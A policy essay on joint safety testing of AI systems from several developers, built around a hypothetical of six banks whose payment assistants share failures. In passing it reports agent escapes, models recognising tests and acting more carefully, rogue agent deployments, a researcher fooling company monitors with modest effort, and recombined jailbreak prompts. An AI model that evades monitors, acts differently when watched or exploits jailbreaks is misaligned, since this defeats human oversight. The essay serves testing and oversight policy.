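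A joint test would put several developers' agents behind the same barrier, and after the escapes in the summer of 2026, nobody can assume that a simulated setting will hold them. Baek and colleagues kept most of their tools on local servers with invented data, so the agents could not do irreversible things in the real world. They connected the agents to a real Slack workspace, however, because Slack was too hard to imitate. That is a reasonable compromise for routine office tasks but a poor one for agents trying to break into a network. A joint test needs a second team to look for open connections before it starts, and somebody who reads the logs as they come in and has the authority to stop the run.

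The other difficulty is that the models may recognise the test. Baek and colleagues saw some behaviour like this. If Ash, Birch and Cedar all become careful when a payment looks artificial, the joint failure rate could be zero in the test and high in real life. Adding more models wouldn't help, because recognising the test would be a common cause of their careful behaviour.

The banks have an unusual advantage because they can run new versions of their assistants on copies of real payments and record the decisions without carrying them out. If an assistant is much more careful in the simulation than on these real records, the organiser should distrust the simulation. The records can't replace the simulation, though, because they don't show how a customer would answer a new question or how other banks would react if a payment were held.

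### Rehearsing with the people in charge

Step 7 has a good precedent in finance. In 2023 the Bank of England began testing how a shock might pass through British markets. The scenario was a sudden jump in the interest rates on government and corporate bonds. About 50 firms took part, including banks, insurers, pension schemes and hedge funds, according to Financial Institutions News' *BoE publishes system-wide stress test results* (2024).

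The exercise had two rounds, according to the Bank of England's *System-wide exploratory scenario*. Firms first reported how the scenario would affect them and what they would do. The Bank then reran the scenario, adjusted for the behaviour and interactions it had seen in the first round. Both the firms and the market proved fairly resilient. But the Hedge Fund Law Report's *Bank of England's First System-Wide Exploratory Scenario Involved Hedge Fund Default* notes that firms other than banks overestimated how easily they could get cash, which could have made the shock worse under different conditions. In *The SWES*, a Bank of England speech, Foulger (2024) concluded that exercises limited to one sector can't find all such problems, because firms can each act rationally and still create a risk together.

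The six banks could use the same method. The organiser tells them that Ash has stopped working at 10 a.m. on a payday and asks what they would do. Both Ash banks plan to switch to Birch. The organiser separately asks Birch's developer, which says it can take on only one of them that day. In the second round the organiser passes this on, and the banks revise their plans. One may decide to pay for reserved capacity, and the other to hold large payments for staff to handle.

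The analogy does not hold for the AI systems themselves. A financial firm's description of what it would do is useful evidence because the people who write it will probably make the decision. A model's description of its own future behaviour is much less reliable, so the organiser has to run the model. The Bank could also express most of the effects in pounds, while wrongly held payments, leaked messages and lost trust have no common unit. A scenario exercise explores what could happen without estimating how likely it is.

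In December 2025 the Bank launched a second exercise, also in two rounds, on private markets (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE launches system-wide exploratory scenario exercise focussing on private markets*, 2025). AI systems change faster than markets do, so step 8 should include events that trigger a retest as well as a scheduled date. A new model version, a rewritten set of instructions or a change of data supplier should each lead to a shorter test. If a test with 300 scams finds no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is still 1%, but such a test may be enough to catch an update that has gone badly wrong. Half of the cases should be new, in case a developer has learned to pass the old ones.

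### What cross-developer tests have found so far

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports tests of four OpenAI models and two Claude models, in which a Claude-based agent invented the situations and played the users. Every model except OpenAI's o3 struggled to some degree with sycophancy, the tendency to flatter or agree with users too readily, and all six sometimes encouraged simulated users who seemed to have delusions. A bank that replaced one of these models with another would have had little protection against that shared weakness.

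The companies' models differed more on other tests. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing than the Claude models to help with harmful requests. In its half of the exchange, OpenAI (2025) found that the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in its tests for invented facts, while o3 and o4-mini answered more often and made more mistakes.

Neither company aimed for a precise comparison. The Claude-based agent improvised its conversations, so two models rarely faced the same one, and OpenAI used some attacks that people had developed against its own models. For these reasons, the exchange couldn't produce a joint failure rate, though it was good at finding problems that a developer had overlooked in its own work. The models are also several generations old now.

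The government exercise with the two anonymous agents came closer to a common test. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how institutes from several countries tested for fraud and leaks of sensitive information in nine languages. Singapore ran the main tests, and other members translated the tasks and checked the results. The agents' tools only imitated real actions. The best pass rates, about 60–70% on a few kinds of task, were far below the roughly 99% in an earlier exercise based on conversation, though the models and topics had also changed.

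The institutes learned most about how to test. The two models that graded the agents disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, and in most languages they were too lenient. The six banks can avoid much of this problem because checking whether a payment went out doesn't require a model. In a separate hacking test, faults in the test computers affected 13–40% of the tasks that the agents failed. In a joint test, such faults can be mistaken for a weakness that the systems share, just as faulty answer keys can.

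For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw reasoning, and to private information about how the companies used and monitored them. METR concluded that the agents inside these companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission, but could not make a large one that would survive a determined effort to shut it down.

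In one part of the work, a researcher spent several weeks inside Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI to test the existing monitors, and disabled or fooled them with modest effort, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026). The monitors would have caught the attempt almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming.

METR assessed whole companies over the same month and planned to do so again in late 2026. This approach suits step 8 better than a test tied to one model's release. But each company could leave without anyone knowing and remove private information from the public report. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Readers therefore can't tell whether all four companies' monitors had the same gap, which is the most important thing for an ecosystem-wide test to find out.

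The strictest shared test so far is by FAR.AI, a research organisation that also tests models for developers before release. Its *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (July 2026) compares four models under the same attacks. The testers broke known jailbreaks, meaning ways round a model's safeguards, into parts and recombined them automatically into several hundred thousand prompts. They then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in an area such as biology.

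The testers needed $58 to get harmful information from Grok 4.5 in every area they tested, and less than $300 to jailbreak Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with their tools would cost more than $14,000. These figures are for a low-effort attacker, so an expert might succeed for less.

FAR.AI argues that the weakest models largely determine the safety of the whole ecosystem, because someone who wants help with a weapon can try one model after another and needs only one to fail. For the banks, by contrast, the worst scam is one that gets past all three models. The banks therefore need a joint failure rate, while the cost of the cheapest jailbreak is a better measure for FAR.AI's main question. FAR.AI's comparison could still help the banks if it also showed which attacks worked on more than one model, but the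 published summary gives costs for each model separately.

### Who has time to run all this?

Outside evaluators are already short of time. Some said in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that developers now give them days instead of weeks before a release. They often have to share one connection with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit.

The banks' test would be hard to run within such a limit. With 10,000 payments, two assistants for each model and three attempts at every case, the test would require 60,000 runs of each developer's model. At 1,000 runs an hour, that would take two and a half days, not counting the time needed to read the results or run simulations.

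Difficult tests also cost more. Chris Canal of the testing company EquiStamp told Axios that a harder hacking test would need secret software flaws, which can sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Fifty would cost $2.5 million to $5 million, and a clean result on all 50 would still allow a joint failure rate of about 6%. The sample-size problem is therefore worst for some of the most dangerous abilities.

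The banks' assistants are already in use, so the organiser can test them at any time of year and concentrate on the connections that the map identified. But somebody still has to test new models before release, and the same small group may do both. If joint testing took them away from checks on single models, it could increase the overall risk.

### Repairing a weakness that everyone shares

Suppose the organiser finds wording that makes all three models release a fraudulent payment. Publishing it would immediately help criminals. Telling only Ash's developer could also be dangerous, because criminals might work out the wording from the fix to Ash and use it against Birch and Cedar.

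CERT/CC, a coordination centre, has dealt with this problem in ordinary software since 1988. It takes in reports of flaws, works with all the affected companies on repairs, and arranges for everyone to keep the flaws secret until the repairs are ready. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) proposes a similar clearing house for AI. The clearing house would grade each jailbreak on a common scale, tell all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at the same time, and publish the finding after a limited period. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which would probably submit many of the reports, but the problems the paper describes are specific enough to take seriously.

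Researchers who submit a biological or chemical jailbreak to OpenAI's or Anthropic's reward programme must sign a confidentiality agreement. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that these agreements don't clearly allow a researcher to warn other developers about the same flaw. Other companies have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that it produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automatic reply. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks on Fable 5 explicitly lets researchers tell other affected companies. Developers in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, also have an agreement to share such information, though outsiders don't know how much they use it.

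Sharing the exact wording with more people raises the risk of a leak, so the organiser should give it only to the engineers who have to repair the models. The banks need only know which kind of payment is affected, so that they can start sending those payments to staff before any repair exists. Complete secrecy would offer weak protection anyway, since FAR.AI's testers found parts of some successful jailbreaks on public forums.

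After the repair, the organiser should test new versions of the trick as well as the original, in case the developers have blocked only one sentence. The map may also need an update, because if all three developers fix the problem with the same filter, that filter becomes a new common cause of failure.

### Is a weaker model worth having for variety?

Adding a second model is an obvious remedy when the two models' errors don't fully overlap. In the test, Ash missed 5% of the scams. Suppose Birch missed 4% of the scams that Ash also missed, measured as a share of all scams, and Cedar missed only 2%. Cedar would be the better second check for a bank that already uses Ash, even though it is the weakest of the three models, because it catches more of what Ash misses. The bank would have to pay for two models, and it would hold more legitimate payments because either model could stop one.

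Zinner's tests offer some support for changing the model. Replacing one model in a group with another made the group's errors differ more than giving the models different sources of evidence did, the reverse of the study's prediction. Each replacement also changed the service and settings around the model, so the switch to a different developer may not explain the result.

Using Cedar *instead of* Ash is harder to justify. Suppose criminals try 1,000 scams, ten times at each of the six banks. If every bank uses Ash, 50 scams succeed all 60 times, which makes 3,000 thefts. Now suppose two of the banks switch to Cedar, which misses 12%. Only 20 scams get past both models everywhere, and they account for 1,200 thefts. Another 30 get past Ash alone and 100 get past Cedar alone, which could add up to 3,200 more. How many of those happen depends on how quickly the banks that catch a scam warn the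 others:

| Share of attempts made before the warning takes effect | Thefts if all six banks use Ash | Thefts if two banks use Cedar |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,000 | 1,200 |
| Half | 3,000 | 2,800 |
| All | 3,000 | 4,400 |

Using different models helps only if the warning arrives before about 56% of the attempts. Without shared warnings, the two banks that chose the weaker model would only expose their customers to more fraud. Even with fast warnings, most of the benefit goes to the other four banks' customers, so those two banks have little reason to switch unless someone shares the cost. A regulator that required different models without arranging for warnings could make the whole group less safe.

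The organiser and the banks should agree on how they will respond before they see any results, because a bank that has just done badly will find reasons to doubt the test. For this example, the possible results would support these decisions:

| Result | Decision it supports |
|---|---|
| Several banks depend on one cloud region or data feed | Test its loss first, then pay for a backup that doesn't depend on it |
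| One model fails often and the others catch its mistakes | Repair or replace that model; no joint action is necessary |
| All models miss scams that staff catch | Send those payments to staff, look for a common cause and coordinate the repair |
| All models and most staff miss the same scams | Delay such payments and phone the customer; another model probably won't help |
| A shared bad input raises joint failures | Check the feed against a second source before the assistants use it |
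| Harm appears only when the assistants interact | Require a person's approval before one bank's hold can trigger another's |
| The banks' emergency plans depend on the same spare capacity | Reserve capacity in advance and decide which payments come first |
| No joint failure in 3,000 sound tests | Continue at the present scale, with loss limits that allow for a rate of 0.1%, and keep testing against attackers |
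| The models recognised the test, or the test itself was faulty | Treat the result as unknown and don't expand the assistants' powers until a better test is ready |

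## Who could run such tests, and would rivals take part?

The organiser of the six banks' test would need inside access to competing banks and competing developers. Some of the work needs no permission, because anyone can buy access to a released model. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test it developed with the US government's AI testing centre. Scale ran it on roughly 30 leading models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. The models were generally about 50% accurate, and they mostly answered even when they recognised that a question might have a dangerous use. Scale could calculate a joint failure rate from each model's answer to each question, without asking any developer.

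An organiser needs cooperation to test models before release, switch off their safeguards, or see how a bank or an army has connected the models to its own records. Four kinds of organisation might get that cooperation.

### Four possible hosts

| Host | Power to compel a test | Access to models | Independence | Military and internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National AI institute, such as the US centre | None | Early access if developers agree | Part of the government | Tests models for security risks; learns about internal use if developers report it |
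| Financial supervisor | Over banks and some of their suppliers | Through the banks' systems | Independent of developers | Sees use inside banks, but not in the military |
| Industry body, such as the Frontier Model Forum | None | Whatever members share | Members pay for it | Could see members' internal use, but not the military's |
| International network of institutes | None | Whatever national institutes can get | No single government controls it | Depends on what each country volunteers |

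The US centre has the most relevant experience. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the Trump administration has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Under voluntary agreements with major developers, it evaluates models before release for risks such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). An executive order of 2 June 2026 added a voluntary framework for early government access. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

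CAISSI is small and its independence is in doubt. It gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has no permanent head and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked staff to report to it informally. Critics fear that officials could soften or suppress findings, while others hope closer ties to the president will bring more money. Either way, a developer that fails a joint test could reasonably wonder whether politics had affected the result.

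A financial supervisor has less expertise in AI but much more authority over the banks. It could tell all six to run the same cases and hand over every answer. In the European Union, a 2022 law on the digital resilience of finance also lets supervisors designate technology suppliers as critical and inspect them. The first list, from November 2025, included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic. The same law allows several financial firms to share one simulated attack on a common supplier, if the supplier agrees. This is close to what the six banks need. However, a financial supervisor would learn nothing about a weakness that affects only hospitals or armies.

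The Frontier Model Forum can bring competing developers together more easily than a government can. Its members agreed in March 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. They could use the same channel to compare failures, but a member can withhold an embarrassing result, and the Forum has no power over developers that never joined.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has already shown that institutes from several countries can run a test together. But it depends on what each member can obtain in its own country, and China was not a founding member. It is therefore better suited to writing a common testing method than to investigating a company.

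The supervisor is the best host for the banks' tests. It can start with systems already in use, borrow test cases from a national institute and ask the industry body to arrange repairs. No equally good host exists for tests of unreleased models or military systems.

### What the law can require

The European Commission has the strongest powers over developers. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer. If these aren't enough to show whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can ask for access to the model and its source code, require the developer to reduce a risk, and take the model off the EU market. It can fine a developer that refuses access up to 3% of its worldwide annual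 turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act allows evaluations of individual models but doesn't require anyone to take part in a joint test. The Commission could still evaluate Ash, Birch and Cedar at the same time and give all three the same test cases. It would need a legal reason for each evaluation, and the Act doesn't settle whether a suspected shared weakness would be enough.

The Act also excludes AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If a bank and an army both use Ash, the Commission can examine the model sold to the bank but not the army's system. The Atlantic Council's *Second-order impacts of civil artificial intelligence regulation on defense* argues that civil rules still affect the military, because they influence which tools it can buy. A repair made to Ash for the bank might therefore reach the army too, though nobody would have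 tested the army's own instructions and connections. The Act is less clear about models that a developer uses only internally. Its preamble treats some of them as being on the market, such as those essential to a service the developer sells.

American states have begun to require outside checks. Illinois's SB 315 requires safety audits. In California, AB 1405 began in 2025 as a proposal for a register of AI auditors, and SB 813 as a plan for the state to approve private bodies to certify developers. The laws California adopted in autumn 2026 create a process for validating auditors, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It also sets up an AI oversight office in the Department of Financial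 Services, so one regulator will deal with both banks and AI developers. All these laws put duties on each developer separately, and none appears to let a state order several developers to take part in a common test.

Congress may change this. The FRONTIER Act, a bill on the largest models, would have barred states from adding their own duties on audits and incident reports. On 19 November its co-author Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed letting stricter state laws survive, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Another bill, the American AI Security Act, would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release, along with information about their training, safety tests and deployment plans. The reviews would last 30 days and could be extended by another 30, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory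 AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Even these reviews would cover only one model at a time. Democrats won both chambers in November, but they will have to work with a Republican president, so neither bill is certain to become law.

As of December 2026, a regulator that wanted to test several developers' models together would have to combine powers written for single companies or persuade the companies to volunteer.

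### What companies have promised

On 29 September, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised internal controls on its models, a team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee to oversee the work. The accord sets no penalties and names no agency to supervise it, according to Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord*. It also does not specify who the auditors will be or exactly what they must test.

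The signatories and the government met again on 3 December to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire auditors by 31 December and to adopt minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. They "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance, also by 31 January.

Those steps are useful for checking individual companies, but for a joint test the choice of auditors matters most. If six companies hire six auditors with different methods, nobody will be able to compare the results. If they all hire the same firm, it can look for weaknesses they share, but an error in its methods will affect all six audits, as the faulty connection in Irregular's tests affected several developers. The companies have also promised to meet regularly to develop standards, and those meetings would be a good place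 to agree on a common set of cases. Amazon, Microsoft and the Chinese developers are not signatories.

Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a company, could help sooner. If METR, which has worked inside several developers, found the same gap in two companies' monitoring, it would know that the gap was shared when neither company did. Ordinary confidentiality terms could stop it from telling them. Contracts could allow an evaluator to warn both companies of a shared weakness without naming either, which would cost far less than a full joint test.

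Government guidance published on 16 October also asks developers to report "control incidents" voluntarily to CAISSI and the NSA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. In these incidents, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. The guidance also covers near-misses. Because many of these happen during training or testing, the reports could give the government a rare view of developers' internal use of AI.

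The definition leaves a gap, however. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that if an attacker tricks an agent with hidden instructions, the guidance treats the agent's actions as instructed. A trick that worked on Ash, Birch and Cedar could therefore go unreported, even though it would be a shared weakness of the kind a joint test is meant to find.

### Why a company might refuse

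A developer's first worry is that a joint test will expose its secrets. Records from the test may reveal how its filters work, and early access shows what it plans to release. The June executive order promises to protect confidential information and intellectual property (SiliconANGLE, 2026), but the government's promise doesn't stop rival companies' staff from leaking them. The host should therefore let each developer run its model on its own computers and send back only the model's answers.

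Competition law is a separate problem. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies over alleged coordination to "pace" development, and Crowell & Moring warns that the accord's meetings on standards could raise similar concerns. An agreement about release dates could restrict what customers can buy. Joint testing should be easier to defend if an independent host counts past test failures without discussing prices or future products. If a regulator orders the test, companies have an even better defence because they did not choose to coordinate.

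Companies may be especially afraid of ranking poorly. METR avoided comparing the four companies it studied, which probably made it easier for them to take part. Removing names offers only limited protection when so few companies are involved. If the host publishes three developers' scores without names, each developer can recognise its own and has a 50% chance of correctly matching the other two to its rivals.

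The joint failure rate is less embarrassing for any one developer, because it counts only the cases that every model failed. It can still hurt sales, though. A bank that pays for Birch to check Ash's decisions may switch to Cedar if the test shows that Birch misses nearly all the scams that Ash misses. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to take part if their models are unusual, and to stay away if their models have close substitutes.

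Aviation offers a way to encourage honest reports. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report dangerous incidents to the space agency NASA, which removes their names before it shares the lessons. NASA doesn't regulate airlines, so pilots aren't reporting to the agency that could punish them. The host of AI tests could likewise collect reports of near-misses and leave fines to a separate regulator. Removing names would work less well in AI, since a handful of developers are much easier to identify than thousands of pilots.

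Customers can also insist that developers take part. The six banks could refuse to renew a contract unless the developer joins the test. The US Department of War has even more influence as a buyer, but so far it has used that influence to get new models quickly and with fewer restrictions on their use.

### What rival states would tell each other

In September 1983 a Soviet warning system mistook sunlight on clouds for American missiles. The United States could gain nothing from that fault, and might have suffered a nuclear attack because of it. If two rivals' AI systems share a fault that could start a war by accident, each benefits when the other repairs it.

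A country may have reason to keep secret a fault that lets an enemy disable a system. Suppose American testers discover a phrase that makes both American and Chinese logistics systems send supplies to the wrong port. Sharing the discovery would help China protect its supplies, so the United States could instead quietly repair its own system and save the phrase for use in a war.

Secrecy is riskier if the same weakness exists in American banks and hospitals. To protect them, the government would have to tell commercial developers, and Chinese engineers might learn about the weakness from the repair. Suppose the government values the secret at 10 and expects a loss of 100 if China finds the weakness and uses it first. If repairing American systems would give the secret away, the government does better to keep quiet only if the chance of China finding and using the weakness first is below 10%.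 That chance will rise as AI tools make it easier for both sides to find the same flaws.

Officials may disagree about such a decision. The NSA defends American systems and also breaks into foreign ones, so it has reasons both to repair a weakness they share and to leave it in place. If Jackson is right that managing AI risk helps a country compete, a government also has a reason to run tests at home even if it never shares the results.

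In September, the White House announced an AI dialogue with China that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). According to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*, the dialogue's aims include sharing good practice for testing advanced models and setting up a direct channel to warn of serious incidents. Both would help with ecosystem-wide testing, and neither requires a country to reveal how its own systems performed.

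Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This agreement goes beyond the two countries' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. But Bessent referred to both "any military decisions" and "major" operations, so the agreement may not cover, for example, the choice of a single target. He also did not describe a way to check whether either side complies.

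There is little reason to expect the US and China to run a joint test soon. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on the day of the meeting, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for safety coordination. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had tightened limits on China's access to advanced AI chips. A more realistic first step would be for the two countries to agree on a list of dangerous situations, such as a false missile warning, and each test its own systems on them in private. Neither could verify the other's tests, but each would have a reason to run them honestly.

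### Sharing results without giving away secrets

The banks' organiser doesn't need to send every result to every participant:

| Result | Who could receive it | What to leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Test method and scoring rules | Everyone | The private test cases |
| Joint failure rate for each kind of task | Everyone, after urgent repairs | The cases that every model failed |
| Wording of an attack that works on several models | Engineers who have to repair the models | Anything the repair doesn't require |
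| Dependence on a shared supplier | The supervisor, the supplier and affected banks | Other customers' contracts and locations |
| Results from a classified system | The ministry that runs it; perhaps a broad band for others | The system's purpose, instructions and exact score |

Two developers can use a form of *private set intersection* to count their shared failures without showing each other their lists. Suppose Ash missed 150 scams and Birch missed 180. Each developer encrypts the case numbers on its list with its own secret key, shuffles them and sends them to the other, which encrypts them again with its own key and reshuffles them. With a suitable method, the order of encryption doesn't matter, so any case on both lists ends up with the same code. By counting the matching codes, the developers might learn that 60 cases overlap, but not which ones.

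Repeating the count could reveal secrets. If Birch's developer removes one case from its list and the total falls from 60 to 59, the developer learns that Ash missed that case. The organiser should therefore fix both lists in advance and allow only one count in each round.

Encryption doesn't stop a developer from lying about its list. If a developer hides 45 failures among 3,000 results, an organiser that reruns 50 cases at random has about an even chance of finding at least one false result. Rerunning 200 raises the chance to about 95%. The organiser can make such checks on a commercial model that it can run. A foreign military is unlikely to allow them, so other countries should treat its reported band as an unverified claim.

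Even a broad result can be sensitive, because criminals will start to forge emergency notices if they learn that every model fails on them.

### One central tester or several?

A single tester would be simpler than several. It could give every model the same cases, keep all the answers together and see patterns that separate testers would miss. Companies and governments would also have one place to report a problem.

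But a central tester needs money and access, and whoever provides them can influence its findings. The Associated Press report on CAISSI suggests how this might happen in a government body. An industry-funded tester faces a similar risk, because developers can threaten to leave.

Delay is also likely. Suppose five developers each release six models or major updates a year, and the tester has two teams that take 30 days for each test. The teams can complete about 24 tests a year for 30 releases, so the tester must leave a fifth of the releases untested, rush its work or let the queue grow. The American AI Security Act would allow deployment if the government missed its deadline, which would protect developers from waiting indefinitely but could let an untested model through.

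A mistaken standard would do more damage if everybody used it. Several testers could catch one another's mistakes, but they would offer much less protection if they copied one another's methods, just as AI models do when they share training data.

Finally, a central tester would hold a list of attacks that work on many of the world's leading models, which would make it a target for spies. In 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools taken from the NSA. One exploited a flaw in Windows that the agency had kept secret for years. Within weeks, attackers used the tool to spread WannaCry, malicious software that disrupted British hospitals. The NSA had some of the best security specialists in the world, so a small testing body shouldn't assume it could keep such a list safe.

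Using several testers creates its own problems. If each keeps the full list of attacks, thieves have more places to steal it from. If they use entirely different cases, nobody can calculate a joint failure rate. Developers may also choose the most lenient tester, much as banks shopped among credit-rating agencies for favourable ratings on risky investments before the 2008 financial crisis.

A common protocol could deal with much of this. The testers would share a core set of test cases, score them the same way, and record every answer and the model's version. Each would also write private cases with its own methods, partly to find mistakes in the core set. No tester would hold every attack, and a small office would combine the results without storing the attacks. To stop developers from choosing a lenient tester, that office could assign testers at random and pay them from a common fund.

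This arrangement would cost more than one central tester, and the office could still become slow or politically controlled. But one bad method or one theft would not compromise every test. The accord's signatories could try it first with their new auditors, if they agreed to let someone else assign an auditor to each company.
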